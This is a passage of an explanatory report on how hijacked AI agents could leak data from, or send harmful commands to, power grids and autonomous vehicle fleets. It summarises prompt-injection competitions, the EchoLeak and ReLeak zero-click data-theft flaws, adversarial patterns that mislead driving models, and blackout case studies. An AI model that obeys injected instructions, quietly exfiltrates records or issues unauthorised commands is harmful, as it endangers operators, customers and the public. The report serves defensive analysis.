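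Attacks that work on research models can be much less effective on finished products. In an earlier study, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published attacks that use stickers to stop software from recognising a stop sign or a speed limit. They tested these on four production car models from some of the best-selling brands in the United States. Of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, 28 had no effect. The average success rate on the production cars was 6.7 per cent, compared with the 51.6 per cent that the original papers reported when they moved their attacks from one research model to another.

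Wang and colleagues attribute much of the difference to memory. Once a car has recognised a sign, it keeps the sign in memory until it has driven past, so a sticker has to prevent recognition throughout the approach. Researchers who score each camera image separately miss this effect.

The result is only partly reassuring about CHAI. The two combinations that worked were completely reliable, so a low average can hide a serious problem in one model of car. The cars also used conventional sign recognition, not vision-language models. Memory that keeps a car from missing a real sign does not protect it against a false one, because the car would remember the false sign too. Still, the success rate against a complete commercial vehicle is probably much lower than the 80 or 90 per cent in claims that a sign "hijacks self-driving cars", though nobody has tested this.

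Attacks on driving models do not need words. In *Physical Adversarial Infrastructure Attacks on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026), a team at Clemson University put specially designed image patterns on bus shelters and billboards in a driving simulator. Dolphins, a vision-language model built for driving, chose an unsafe action in 76 per cent of cases with the patterns and 4 to 6 per cent without them. A filter that removed text from the camera image would not help against such patterns.

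*Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026), by the same team, tests whether a pattern designed to mislead one driving model also works on others. Across three models, patterns kept 73 to 91 per cent of their effect when used on a model they were not designed for. They misled that model in 65 to 79 per cent of video frames during the critical approach. Some safety designs assume that a camera error will last only a few frames, but these errors would last longer.

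These results weaken the case for mixing models. Few attacks in the nuclear simulation worked on more than one model, but most in the driving simulation did, probably because the driving models have parts in common. Two of the three use closely related components to process images, and patterns transferred most easily between those two. The third uses a different component but was still substantially vulnerable. All three are fairly small open models that rely on a camera alone, so the figures may not hold for a commercial system. An operator who wants a second model as a backup should check what the two share, because different brand names are little assurance that the models have different weaknesses.

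### Newer models

NRT-Bench used small models, and GPT-4o is old by the standards of late 2026. Tests show that later models resist hidden instructions much better, at least in office work.

The largest such test was a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). The agents used business tools, wrote code or operated a computer in 41 scenarios that the organisers drew up with AI companies and the British AI Security Institute. In nearly all of them, an attack counted as a success only if the agent also gave its user no sign that anything had gone wrong.

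Attackers succeeded in 0.5 per cent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, and in 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least resistant. General ability was a poor guide to resistance, as Gemini 2.5 Pro was also highly capable. A buyer therefore can't assume that a model good at engineering problems will also resist manipulation.

The organisers made the attackers' job easier than usual. Participants could read the agent's conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks limited to a single message. The test did not cover longer campaigns like those in NRT-Bench, where the attacker can respond to the agent.

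A low success rate per attempt is less reassuring when attackers can easily make many attempts. In the competition, successful attacks on every model grew roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign of levelling off. Some approaches also worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several developers. This overlap is another reason to doubt that the near-absence of shared failures in NRT-Bench would last against attackers looking for them. However, participants could reuse what had worked on one model against the next, which probably inflated the overlap.

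Results have improved further since then. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, compared with 5.5 per cent against its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on a benchmark from Gray Swan, the company that ran the competition. When Opus 5 operated a web browser, none of the attacks in 129 scenarios worked. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for its next release, Claude Mythos 5.1, describes it as the company's most robust model so far on the external benchmark for indirect prompt injection.

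One of these models would probably lose fewer sessions in the simulated nuclear plant than Lee and colleagues recorded, but it is hard to guess how many fewer. A message from the plant manager demanding an urgent exception to procedure would look out of place in the benchmarks, which consist of tasks like sorting email and fixing code, but in a control room some urgent messages from managers are real.

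Progress with web pages may not carry over to cameras either. *Devil in the Lens* (July 2026), a study of AI assistants on wearable devices, placed misleading text in scenes shown to vision-language models. The attacks worked best when the model had to make a decision or give guidance, and navigation and safety judgements were among the most affected tasks. Those are also the tasks closest to driving, and a driverless car has no driver to look up and ignore a bad direction, as someone wearing the device can.

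## What could a hijacked agent leak, and why does it matter?

A hijacked agent that cannot command equipment can still collect an operator's records and send them to an outsider. For a power grid, the most valuable records are engineering documents such as network diagrams, which stay accurate for years. For a vehicle fleet, they are location histories, camera footage and the keys to the company's servers. In the best-documented exposures, people had left such data in badly protected storage, and the published accounts mention no AI. But security researchers have shown that a widely used AI assistant could have leaked private data without any mistake by its user.

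### Why reading is enough

In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, Willison (2025) lists three conditions that together make a leak possible: access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker may have written, and a way to send information out. A control-room assistant that reads operating records, opens suppliers' documents and looks things up online meets all three, even if it cannot control any equipment.

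Agents also bring together records that used to be separate. A utility's drawings, equipment lists and work orders often sit in different systems with different passwords, so an intruder with one stolen account gets only part of them. An agent is more useful when it can search more systems, so its owner has a reason to connect it to all of them. CISA warns that centralising operational data is a risk in itself, because attackers can use the data to cause more targeted physical damage.

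In the work-order example, the network diagram shows that three lines serve the invented town, the maintenance schedule shows that one is out for repair, and the measurements show how heavily the other two are loaded. Each record reveals little on its own, but someone with all three can tell when the town needs both remaining lines.

US rules on grid information follow the same reasoning. NERC (2024) defines a protected category called BES Cyber System Information, where BES stands for bulk electric system, the high-voltage part of the grid. The definition excludes single device names and network addresses without context, but its examples include collections of addresses and the layout of the network. An agent could therefore turn unprotected fragments into protected information during routine work. If an engineer asks it to list every device in a substation with its address, the answer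 may be such a collection, and it may remain in a chat history that nobody has secured.

The controls on this information are also written for human readers. *2026 CMEP IP Risk Element* (Barber, 2026), a presentation for the body that oversees grid reliability in Texas, explains that access means an individual's ability both to obtain the information and to use it. An agent that searches on behalf of a whole department is hard to place on a list of authorised individuals.

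Another US category, critical electric infrastructure information, covers material that federal agencies produce or receive. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) limits it to information that the federal energy regulator or the Secretary of Energy has designated. Fraunhofer's encyclopedia entry *Critical Energy Infrastructure Information* summarises the regulator's test as whether the information could help someone plan an attack and also gives strategic detail beyond a facility's location. A substation's position on a public map would not qualify, but a study of what depends on that substation might.

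### What a grid agent could give away

CISA asks operators to prioritize protecting two classes of data. One is engineering configuration data, which includes network diagrams, equipment inventories, operating sequences, logic diagrams and information about safety systems. This data has "enduring value" to attackers because, while a utility can replace a stolen password in minutes, it cannot redesign its substations every time someone copies the drawings.

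The other class is ephemeral data, such as voltages, temperatures, pressures and flow rates. A single voltage reading is soon useless, but a long series can show how a system behaves and when people use it. CISA adds that a model trained on such data may store it in statistical form, so that it stays accessible for longer than anyone intended. Deleting the original file would not remove what the model had learned from it. An agent that only reads a measurement is not trained on it, but its supplier may log the conversation and later train on the log. Operators therefore need to know what happens to the logs as well as to the data they knowingly provide for training.

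Household meter readings belong with the ephemeral data. CISA does not discuss them, but one reason it gives for protecting measurements is that they reveal patterns of activity. Frequent smart meter readings reveal personal patterns, such as roughly when people get up, go out and leave for a holiday. A leak of meter data therefore mainly puts customers at risk, unlike a leak of network diagrams, which mainly endangers the grid.

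Long before language-model agents existed, a contractor exposed a US utility's engineering records. NERC penalised the utility, which it did not name, in 2018. According to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2018), the contractor improperly copied the data from the utility's network to its own, where anyone online could open it without a password. More than 30,000 records stayed there for 70 days. Energy Policy Update's *NERC fines utility $2.7 million for cyber breach* (2018) reports that some of them concerned SCADA systems and the systems that control physical access to control centres and substations. A security researcher found the data, but the logs also showed visits from unidentified addresses, so nobody knows who else has a copy. The utility agreed to pay a $2.7 million penalty without admitting or denying the violations.

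SecurityWeek notes that many details match a 2016 exposure at Pacific Gas and Electric, a Californian utility. The company first said the exposed data was fake, then admitted that a vendor had exposed its records. If a utility can misjudge data exposed from a plain database, it may find it even harder to work out what an agent has disclosed over months of conversations.

A more recent case also involves a supplier, but the evidence is weaker. ITPro's *Hacker offering US engineering firm data online after alleged breach* describes an offer to sell 892 files, about 139 gigabytes, on three US utilities. The seller claimed to have taken them from a firm that designs power lines and surveys them from the air. The asking price was 6.5 bitcoin, a little under $600,000, which is poor evidence of what the files are worth. Today's General Counsel's *Cyber-Crook Claims Data Was Stolen From Major Utilities*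 reports that nobody had independently confirmed the claims.

### What a vehicle fleet could give away

The largest exposure of vehicle data described here affected around 800,000 electric cars from Volkswagen, Seat, Audi and Skoda. heise online's *Stored in the cloud* reports that Cariad, Volkswagen's software subsidiary, had kept several terabytes of the cars' movement data in Amazon cloud storage without adequate protection. A whistleblower found the exposed data, and journalists at Der Spiegel investigated with the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association. For 460,000 of the cars, the data was detailed enough to draw conclusions about the drivers' lives.

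TechSpot reports that the location data was accurate to ten centimetres for Volkswagen and Seat cars, but only to ten kilometres for Audi and Skoda. A location accurate only to ten kilometres barely identifies a town, so the figure of 460,000 probably overstates how many people a stalker could have followed. The danger was serious for the precise records, some of which came with names, phone numbers and addresses. The owners included politicians and the Hamburg police. Der Spiegel pointed out that the data could show which cars regularly parked outside an intelligence agency or an addiction clinic, and that someone could then blackmail the clinic's patients.

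Cariad said it had collected the data to improve batteries and had never combined it in a way that would identify individuals. An outsider with the files would have been free to do so. The company closed the gap within hours of hearing about it and, according to CPO Magazine, found no evidence that anyone except the researchers had got in. The exposed files contained no customer account passwords or payment details.

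Cariad blamed a misconfiguration, and none of these accounts mentions AI. The credentials for the cloud storage were in a copy of an application's memory that outsiders could reach. A hijacked agent could cause a similar leak even if the storage were configured correctly. If Cariad had given an agent permission to analyse battery data and somebody had hijacked it, the storage system would have treated the agent's requests to read files as those of an authorised user.

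Robotaxi fleets are much smaller, but they record the journeys of many different people. These journeys often start or end at somebody's home. The cars also need cameras that cover the whole street, so their footage can include the faces, number plates and front doors of people who have never used the service and cannot opt out of being filmed.

A hijacked agent could also leak keys to back-end services. Unlike a stolen location history, a stolen key gives new access until somebody cancels it. The harm depends on which service accepts the key. A key to a store of battery statistics exposes data, but one that can release an update could affect the cars themselves. Companies therefore have good reason to keep keys out of every file, log and message that an agent can read.

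### A flaw in an office assistant

In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that can search a company's emails and documents. Cybersecurity Dive reported that an outsider could have stolen sensitive data by sending an organisation an email, without anyone there having to do anything. The researchers described it as the first known attack of this kind on an AI agent.

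SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* gives EchoLeak a severity of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft said that no attacker had used the flaw and that customers did not need to act after the fix. EchoLeak is therefore evidence of what a deployed assistant could disclose, not of an actual theft. According to Willison, Aim Security had reported the flaw in January, so the repair took about five months. Customers could not have made the repair themselves because the service runs on Microsoft's computers.

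On 5 December 2026, after the fix, *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported three similar methods of taking data from the assistant, together named ReLeak. A supplier can repair each flaw as researchers find it, but the problem remains as long as the assistant meets the three conditions on Willison's list, which are that it reads private files, reads outside messages and has some way to send information out.

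Legitimate companies can also ask AI agents for private data. In December 2026, Alibaba Cloud said it would stop sending agents prompts that sought local data and the agents' operating instructions (The Hacker News, *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents*, 2026). The company had used the prompts to prevent abuse of its services. An operator that blocks unknown senders could still let through such a request from a supplier it uses every day.

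These findings apply fairly directly to grid operators, because language models at utilities also mostly do office work, reading the same kinds of emails and documents as Copilot.

### Keeping data in

The simplest defence is to give the agent less data, because it cannot leak what it has never received. CISA advises operators not to share sensitive data with AI models, especially models that outside companies host, and to ask whether a supplier's product can run on the operator's own premises. But some agents need sensitive data. A program that checks whether the grid can run without a particular line has to know how the lines connect, though not the equipment's network addresses. Withholding obviously secret files also does not protect information that is harmless in pieces but sensitive when combined, so somebody has to review everything the agent can access as a whole.

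Operators can also control which way data moves. CISA recommends that the control network push data out to the AI system, so that the AI system never has a standing connection for fetching it. When data must cross into the business network, the agencies advise one-way transfer and an audited staging buffer. A program on the control side copies the required readings or summaries into a holding area that logs each transfer, and the agent works only from those copies. The strictest designs use hardware that can carry signals only one way.

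With this arrangement, a hijacked agent cannot search the control network for more data or send a command back through the link. The copied data is no safer, because it has left the best-protected network and the link lets data flow outward, which is the direction a thief needs. Volkswagen's location data, for example, was exposed in cloud storage rather than in the cars. One-way transfer also suits only agents that read or recommend, because an agent that executes actions needs a path back to the equipment.

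CISA wants operators to log how much data leaves, from which device and under whose identity, and to inspect both prompts and outputs for material that should stay inside. The agent should have its own identity in the logs, separate from those of people and ordinary machines, so that investigators can tell who read a file. Automatic filters can recognise a key or a document marked confidential, but they are less likely to recognise the same facts in different words, and language models are very good at rewording. Logs may also only confirm a loss, as they did for the utility that NERC penalised, and a full record of prompts and answers is itself sensitive data that needs protection.

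Contracts can govern how a supplier handles an operator's data. CISA advises operators to set a data usage policy that specifies where the supplier stores data, how the data is transmitted and how the supplier encrypts it, and to decide whether the supplier may train models on it. It also warns that foreign suppliers may have to obey their own governments even when that harms the customer. Texas RE's *BES Cyber System Information in the Cloud* notes that utilities increasingly entrust protected grid information to other companies by using cloud services. If one of those companies leaks the information in breach of its contract, the utility has a legal claim but cannot undo the leak.

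A large test in 2026 showed how unreliable such promises can be. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes how a team at the industrial security company Dragos sent two million prompts to AI services. Each contained canary tokens, fake secrets that exist nowhere else, so any attempt to use one proves that somebody has read the prompt. Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, reports that the fake secrets included passwords and cloud keys, and that the test ran from July to November. Attackers had broken into at least three companies that run AI models for customers, and none of the three knew until Dragos told them. Intermediaries had also read prompts and passed them to firms that should not have received them, even when the sender had selected "zero data retention", a setting that tells the provider not to keep the prompt.

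The prompts leaked from the companies that processed them, so nobody had to hijack an agent. Dragos sells security products and benefits from alarming results, but the reaction of OpenRouter, a service that forwards prompts to many AI providers, supports Dragos's account. Cornelißen reports that OpenRouter removed three providers, withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints and said it had notified every customer who might be affected. OpenRouter said nobody had broken into its own systems. The published results do not show what share of prompts leaked. A utility that contracts directly with one large provider may run less risk than a customer whose prompts pass through several companies.

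Operators can use this method themselves by planting fake credentials among the records their own agents read. This tests whether a supplier keeps its promises, which a contract cannot do. It works only if the thief tries to use the fake credentials, so someone who steals a network diagram to study it would not set off an alarm.

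## What could unauthorised commands do to a power grid?

Unauthorised commands could black out a town for a few hours or, if they set off a chain of further disconnections, a whole country for most of a day. Attackers have caused the smaller kind of outage, but the evidence for the larger kind comes from accidents. Accidents are a fair guide to the physical consequences, because a breaker opens in the same way whether the cause is a lightning strike, an engineer's mistake or a hijacked agent. No hijacked AI agent appears in the published accounts of the events below.

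### How a disturbance spreads

Losing a power plant lowers the frequency across the whole grid, and losing a line can overload neighbouring lines. Either event can also disturb the voltage, which varies from place to place. Generators have relays that disconnect them when frequency or voltage moves too far from normal, so the first loss can cause others.

If the frequency keeps falling, relays automatically disconnect blocks of customers until demand matches the remaining supply, so that everyone else keeps their power. If this fails to stop the fall, the remaining generators disconnect to prevent damage and the grid collapses. Operators then have to restart it in pieces, using either supply from a neighbouring grid or plants that can start without outside power, and keep supply and demand balanced in each piece as they reconnect it.

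The time available depends partly on the energy stored in the heavy spinning parts of generators and motors. As the frequency falls, these machines slow down and release some of that energy, which delays the fall. A textbook formula gives the initial rate:

df/dt = ΔP × f₀ / (2E)

Here df/dt is how fast the frequency falls, ΔP is the lost power, f₀ is the normal frequency and E is the energy stored in the spinning machines. The frequency falls twice as fast if the lost power doubles or the stored energy halves.

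### Great Britain, 9 August 2019

The table follows an accident in Great Britain from the first loss to full restoration. Its times and figures come from the *Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019) by ESO, the company that ran the British grid at the time.

| Time | Event | Total supply lost | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16:52:33–34 | Lightning hits a line. A wind farm, a steam turbine and some small generators drop out | 1,131 MW | Starts to fall from 50 Hz |
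| 16:52:34 | More small generators disconnect because the frequency is falling too fast | 1,481 MW | Falling |
| 16:52:58 | Reserves halt the fall | 1,481 MW | 49.1 Hz |
| 16:53:31 | A gas turbine trips | 1,691 MW | Falls again after reaching 49.2 Hz |
| 16:53:49 | Relays disconnect customers | 1,691 MW | 48.8 Hz |
| 16:57:15 | Frequency returns to normal, despite the loss of another gas turbine | 1,878 MW | 50 Hz |
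| 17:37 | Local network companies finish reconnecting customers | | |

MacIver, Bell and Nedd (2021), in *An Analysis of the August 9th 2019 GB Transmission System Frequency Incident*, give the operator's estimate of the stored energy that day as about 220 gigawatt-seconds. That is roughly what the country was drawing from the transmission grid every seven or eight seconds. With the first 1,131 megawatts (1.131 gigawatts) gone, the formula gives

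1.131 × 50 / (2 × 220) ≈ 0.13 Hz per second.

Many small generators had relays that disconnected them when the grid's frequency changed by 0.125 Hz per second. The relays were meant to detect when a generator had been cut off from the main grid, but here they responded to a disturbance on the grid itself. The operator estimates that they removed another 350 megawatts of generation, which raised the calculated rate of frequency change to about 0.17 Hz per second.

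At that rate the frequency would have reached 49.1 Hz in about five seconds, but it took about 25. The formula applies only to the first moments, before reserves start supplying power and demand drops with the frequency.

The relays cut off about 3 per cent of demand, and 1.1 million customers lost power for between 15 and 45 minutes. Some of the disruption lasted longer than the outage. About 60 trains shut down when the frequency dropped below 49 Hz, and half of them could not move again until a technician visited. Ipswich hospital lost power because of its own protection systems, not the automatic scheme.

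The operator had reserves to cover the loss of the largest single source, 1,000 megawatts. It described the near-simultaneous failure of two large plants after one lightning strike as extremely rare. MacIver and colleagues reproduced the event in a computer model and found that customers could have kept their power if either more of the contracted reserves had delivered or the small generators had already adopted newer relay settings. Contracted reserves are therefore only a rough guide to how much power will arrive in an emergency.

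### Attacks in Ukraine and Poland

In December 2015 attackers cut power to up to 225,000 customers in three Ukrainian distribution areas for several hours. E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), from the North American electricity industry's centre for sharing security information, rates the impact on the national power system as low because few of the country's customers lost power and the outage was short. The impact on the companies involved was probably critical.

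A second attack, in December 2016, cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour. E-ISAC's *ICS Defense Use Case No. 6* (2017) examines the malware that the attackers reportedly used.

Both outages were brief compared with those that physical destruction can cause. A false command usually leaves a breaker undamaged, so staff can close it again by hand. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Attacks on Ukraine's Electric Grid*, some observers credit Ukraine's resilience against cyberattacks partly to operators' skill with manual controls when they cannot fully see the state of their systems. These observers also credit good security habits, foreign help and long experience of Russian methods, so it is hard to tell how much the manual controls contributed.

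The attacks on Poland on 29 December 2025 hit more sites but affected customers less. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026), from the national computer emergency response team, describes attacks on more than 30 wind and solar farms in cold, snowy weather. The distribution operator lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but they kept generating electricity. On the same day, attackers tried to destroy data at a large heat and power plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. Security software on the plant's computers blocked the attempt.

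Another attack that day, on a smaller plant that heats the homes of 50,000 people, became public only in August 2026, in CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026). The attackers shut down the plant's steam turbine and water treatment system, but staff restored both before anyone lost heating. According to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*, staff began the repair about two hours after the attack, while the intruders were still active, and initially blamed a contractor's mistake.

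The plant's staff reported the failure only for information. CERT Polska investigated because the timing matched that of the other attacks, and it took more than three months to work out what had happened. This is a real case of the confusion between attack and honest error described earlier. The staff's mistaken diagnosis did little harm because restarting the turbine was the right response to either an attack or an error. It would have mattered more if the intruders had tried again before they were discovered.

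The attackers reached the plant through a private mobile data network that it shared with unrelated energy sites. CERT Polska advises operators to protect such networks as carefully as any connection to the internet. The attacks disclosed in January were formally attributed to Russia's Federal Security Service in July 2026, but CERT Polska has not attributed the attack on the smaller plant.

Officials gave different accounts of how close Poland came to a serious outage. A senior minister said that the attacks came "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people. But CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* cites analyses showing that the grid would have remained stable even if all 30 farms had stopped generating. The minister's figure matches the number of customers who get heat from the large plant, so the two statements may be about different dangers. The analyses are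 better evidence about the stability of the electricity supply than the minister's remark, though they cover only the conditions of that period.

The farms kept running because the attackers damaged remote-control equipment that generation did not depend on. That independence would not protect a farm from an agent with working controls and permission to use them, because the farm would still stop if it received a valid instruction to do so. CERT Polska warns that the attackers' level of access created a risk of disruption to generation at the farms.

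### The cost of a wide outage: Spain and Portugal, April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. Official inquiries have found no cyberattack behind it. The Government of Spain (2025) assigned more than 75 people to investigate the grid operator, the control centres and the power plants. They found security weaknesses but no evidence that an attack had caused the blackout. Insurance Journal (2025) reported in October that the board chair of ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, had also said that nothing in its findings indicated an attack. When its expert panel finished in March 2026, ENTSO-E (2026) listed only failures of grid equipment, settings and operation as causes. A month later, apd.cat's *Blackout of 28-A* (2026) reported that the known technical reports still ruled out an attack.

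The problem was high voltage. Generators can hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power, the part of the power in an alternating-current grid that does no useful work but affects voltage. Many Spanish renewable plants ran in a mode that did not respond to voltage, and some conventional plants absorbed less reactive power than they should have. Shortly after noon, operators took standard measures against oscillations, which are swings of power across the grid. These measures reduced the oscillations but also raised the voltage.

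According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), plants supplying 355 megawatts disconnected around Granada at 12:32:57. Plants supplying another 727 megawatts disconnected in Badajoz 19 seconds later, followed after one more second by 928 megawatts in several provinces. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) explains that each disconnection reduced the absorption of reactive power, which raised the voltage at neighbouring plants and caused their relays to disconnect them too. The system had collapsed by 12:33:30.

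Relays in both countries disconnected customers automatically, as they had in Britain, but could not stop the collapse. Disconnecting customers corrects a shortage of supply, but it does not reduce high voltage and can make it worse by leaving the lines more lightly loaded.

Restoring power took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to Digital Substation, a trade publication. Other figures show that about 1 per cent of Spain's demand was still missing at 07:00 the next morning, more than 18 hours after the collapse, which suggests that some Spanish customers waited longer. The 16-hour figure probably refers to the high-voltage network, which has to be running before local networks can reconnect everyone.

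Estimates of the blackout's cost to Spain range from under 400 million to 1.6 billion euros. The employers' association CEOE published the highest estimate, about 0.1 per cent of annual output, within two days of the blackout, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The government's preliminary estimate was up to 800 million euros, according to Catalan News' *Spain estimates blackout losses at up to €800m* (2025). The lowest estimate is from CaixaBank Research's *The economic impact of the blackout in detail*, which used the bank's card and cash data. Household spending fell by 34 per cent on the day, but households made up for more than half of the lost spending over the next two days.

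CaixaBank assumed that only household spending suffered, so its figure leaves out losses such as the damaged industrial ovens that employers reported and the week or more they expected oil refineries to need to resume full operation. The true cost was probably higher. The employers made their own estimate too early to include the recovery in spending, so it may be too high.

The blackout also killed people. Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, count eight officially reported deaths, half of them linked to fires, carbon monoxide and other dangers of improvised light, heat or power. They also compared all deaths with the number expected without a blackout. In Spain they found about 167 extra deaths, mostly among women aged 85 and over, across the day of the blackout and the next two days (plausible range 28 to 300). They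 found no clear increase in Portugal.

Over the full week, the increase in deaths in Spain was no longer clear. One explanation is that some very frail people died a few days earlier than they otherwise would have. The weather was mild, and a similar outage during Poland's snowstorms could well have been deadlier, since homes would have lost heating as well as light.

### Solar inverters and vendor clouds

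A solar inverter converts the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current the grid uses. Many inverters connect to their vendor's cloud service, which collects their readings and may also change their settings or update their software.

A compromised account in a utility's control room normally gives access to that utility's equipment, while a compromised vendor account may give access to inverters in many utilities' areas and in several countries. Thousands of household inverters changing their output together can have a large effect on the grid, even though a single one hardly matters. If a vendor gave an AI agent authority over its whole fleet, hijacking that agent could affect all of those areas at once.

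*Agreement Is Not Assurance* cites a 2025 disclosure of 46 flaws that could have let outsiders take over fleets of inverters. The flaws were in the inverters and cloud platforms of three major vendors, so the risk extends beyond one badly run company. The number of flaws does not show how much generation an intruder could have controlled, and vendors can repair flaws once they know about them.

Small generators have already affected large grids by accident. In Britain, many disconnected within about a second because their relays had similar settings. In Spain, large numbers of solar installations below one megawatt disconnected as the voltage rose. Digital Substation notes that local network operators could not see the output of these installations in real time. The same command sent to many generators could make them disconnect together even without a grid disturbance.

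Some of the readings that grid operators receive from small generators also pass through these clouds. An intruder there might therefore be able to mislead operators about the state of the grid as well as change the inverters' output. Coordinated false readings can pass the standard tests for bad data, so any check on an agent's commands that uses the same readings could fail.

The danger depends more on the compromised sites' share of the electricity supply than on their number. The 30 Polish farms provided too small a share of the country's supply to destabilise it, and compromising a vendor with a small market share may not destabilise a grid either.

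### Don't relays and reserves already contain bad commands?

A healthy grid can usually withstand a single bad command. Grid operators keep the system in a state where it can lose any one line or plant and stay within its limits. On the day of the 2019 outage, lightning struck mainland Britain 2,106 times in the two hours before 17:00. Two other transmission lines tripped that day after strikes in their area, and both returned to service without any loss of supply. One unauthorised command to open a line should therefore cause a local outage at worst, and often customers would notice nothing.

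This depends on the grid being as healthy as its operators believe. In the town example, one line was already out for repair, so a single command was enough to cause a blackout. Operators allow for planned repairs, but they can't allow for a fault they have not noticed or a measurement someone has falsified.

Several commands at once are a bigger problem because operators size their reserves to cover the largest single loss. That makes sense when big failures are mostly independent, since two will then rarely coincide, but one intruder or hijacked agent could cause several together. An attacker could deliberately arrange a coincidence that the British operator called extremely rare as an accident. Spain's grid had passed the single-failure test on the morning of its blackout, according to Digital Substation, but it collapsed when many plants disconnected together.

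Protective relays are better at protecting equipment than at keeping customers supplied. A valid command to open a breaker creates no electrical fault, so a relay does not respond until another line overloads or the voltage moves out of range, and then it disconnects more equipment. Disconnecting correctly protected each Spanish plant that did so, but the combined effect was a blackout. At least ten disconnections did not comply with the rules, so some relays disconnected plants that should have stayed connected.

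Human operators are a weaker defence against commands that look plausible. They can quickly reverse an absurd command, but they may let one stand if it comes with a sensible reason, which language models are good at writing. Steps that are each reasonable can also together use up a grid's safety margin, as when the Spanish operators' correct response to the oscillations left the voltage higher. Contingency analysis can reveal a shrinking margin if its data are accurate, but this helps only if somebody acts on the result.

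The grid agents that developers describe in public can only recommend actions, so a person would have to approve each command in such a series. This protects against many commands arriving at once, but the protection would disappear if utilities let agents execute actions without approval. In Britain, customers were disconnected 76 seconds after the lightning strike, and in Spain the grid collapsed 33 seconds after the first of the three large disconnections. Operators cannot review a series of commands and reverse the bad ones in that time, so any limit on how much an agent may switch has to be in force before it sends the first command.

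## What could unauthorised commands do to vehicles and traffic?

Unauthorised commands could crash a single car, but the larger danger to a city is a whole fleet stopping in the road at once. Attackers have rarely caused either, so the best evidence of how a stopped fleet affects traffic comes from two accidental stoppages, in San Francisco in December 2025 and in Wuhan in March 2026.

### Three scales of harm

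The harm depends on how many vehicles an attacker can affect. A fake or altered road sign can mislead the cars that pass it. A stolen account may let an attacker send remote commands to a particular car. An attacker who controls the servers, maps or software updates that a fleet shares can affect every vehicle in it. A hijacked agent could be the driving system of a single car or the software a company uses to assign trips or release updates.

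For infrastructure, the fleet matters most, because all its cars run the same software and share its weaknesses, whereas human drivers make different mistakes at different times. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled almost its entire fleet in June 2026 after several cars had driven past ramp closures into construction sites. Most of the recalled cars had probably never done this, but they could all have made the same mistake in the same place. Shared software also makes repairs quicker, since one update can correct every car.

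| Scale | Observed | Demonstrated by researchers | Only inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vehicle misled by its surroundings | Driving errors with no attacker | Printed signs that change a test model's orders | A crash caused by a planted sign |
| One vehicle commanded remotely | Former employee disabling customers' cars, one after another | A Jeep losing power and brakes; cars unlocked and started through online accounts | A hijacked AI agent sending such commands |
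| Whole fleet | Fake orders that jammed a district with taxis; accidental robotaxi stoppages | A manufacturer's access to the power controls of its buses | A deliberate halt of a robotaxi fleet; unsafe driving after a corrupted update |

### Reaching a single car

The experiments with printed signs did not test a robotaxi on a public road. But robotaxis misjudge their surroundings even without an attacker. On 4 July 2026 a Waymo carrying passengers drove over a lit firework, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). One misled car mostly endangers its passengers and the people nearby, but even a car that only stops can do serious harm if it stops in the wrong place. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) mentions a Waymo that blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas.

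The best-known remote attack on a car was a demonstration in July 2015. The security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took over a Jeep Cherokee from miles away while Andy Greenberg, a *Wired* journalist who had agreed to the test, was driving it. They disabled the accelerator on a motorway, and the Jeep slowed to a crawl in traffic. Later, in a car park, they disabled the brakes and it slid into a ditch. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles to update their software, and the operator of the mobile network that connected them blocked the route the researchers had used. Nobody had attacked a customer's car this way, but the recall shows that one flaw can affect many vehicles when models share a component.

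Researchers later found flaws that gave access to far more cars but much less control over each. In 2024 Sam Curry and three colleagues showed that an outsider could locate, unlock and start millions of Kias through the company's online services. Later that year Curry and Shubham Shah found a flaw that gave similar access to Subarus in the United States, Canada and Japan, including a year of each car's location history. Neither flaw let an attacker control a moving car's steering or brakes. Both companies fixed the flaws in their own systems before the researchers published, so owners did not have to act.

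The Subaru flaw was in a system that the company's staff used for their normal work. Fixing it would not stop a hijacked AI agent that had the staff's permission to send commands.

In at least two cases, people have used valid commands like these to do harm, without AI. In 2010 a former employee of a car dealer in Austin disabled more than 100 customers' cars through a system the dealer kept for late payers. In September 2022 attackers placed fake orders that sent dozens of Yandex taxis to the same part of Moscow, where they jammed the roads for less than an hour. The taxis' human drivers could recognise a false order and leave, whereas a driverless car would wait for its passenger or new instructions.

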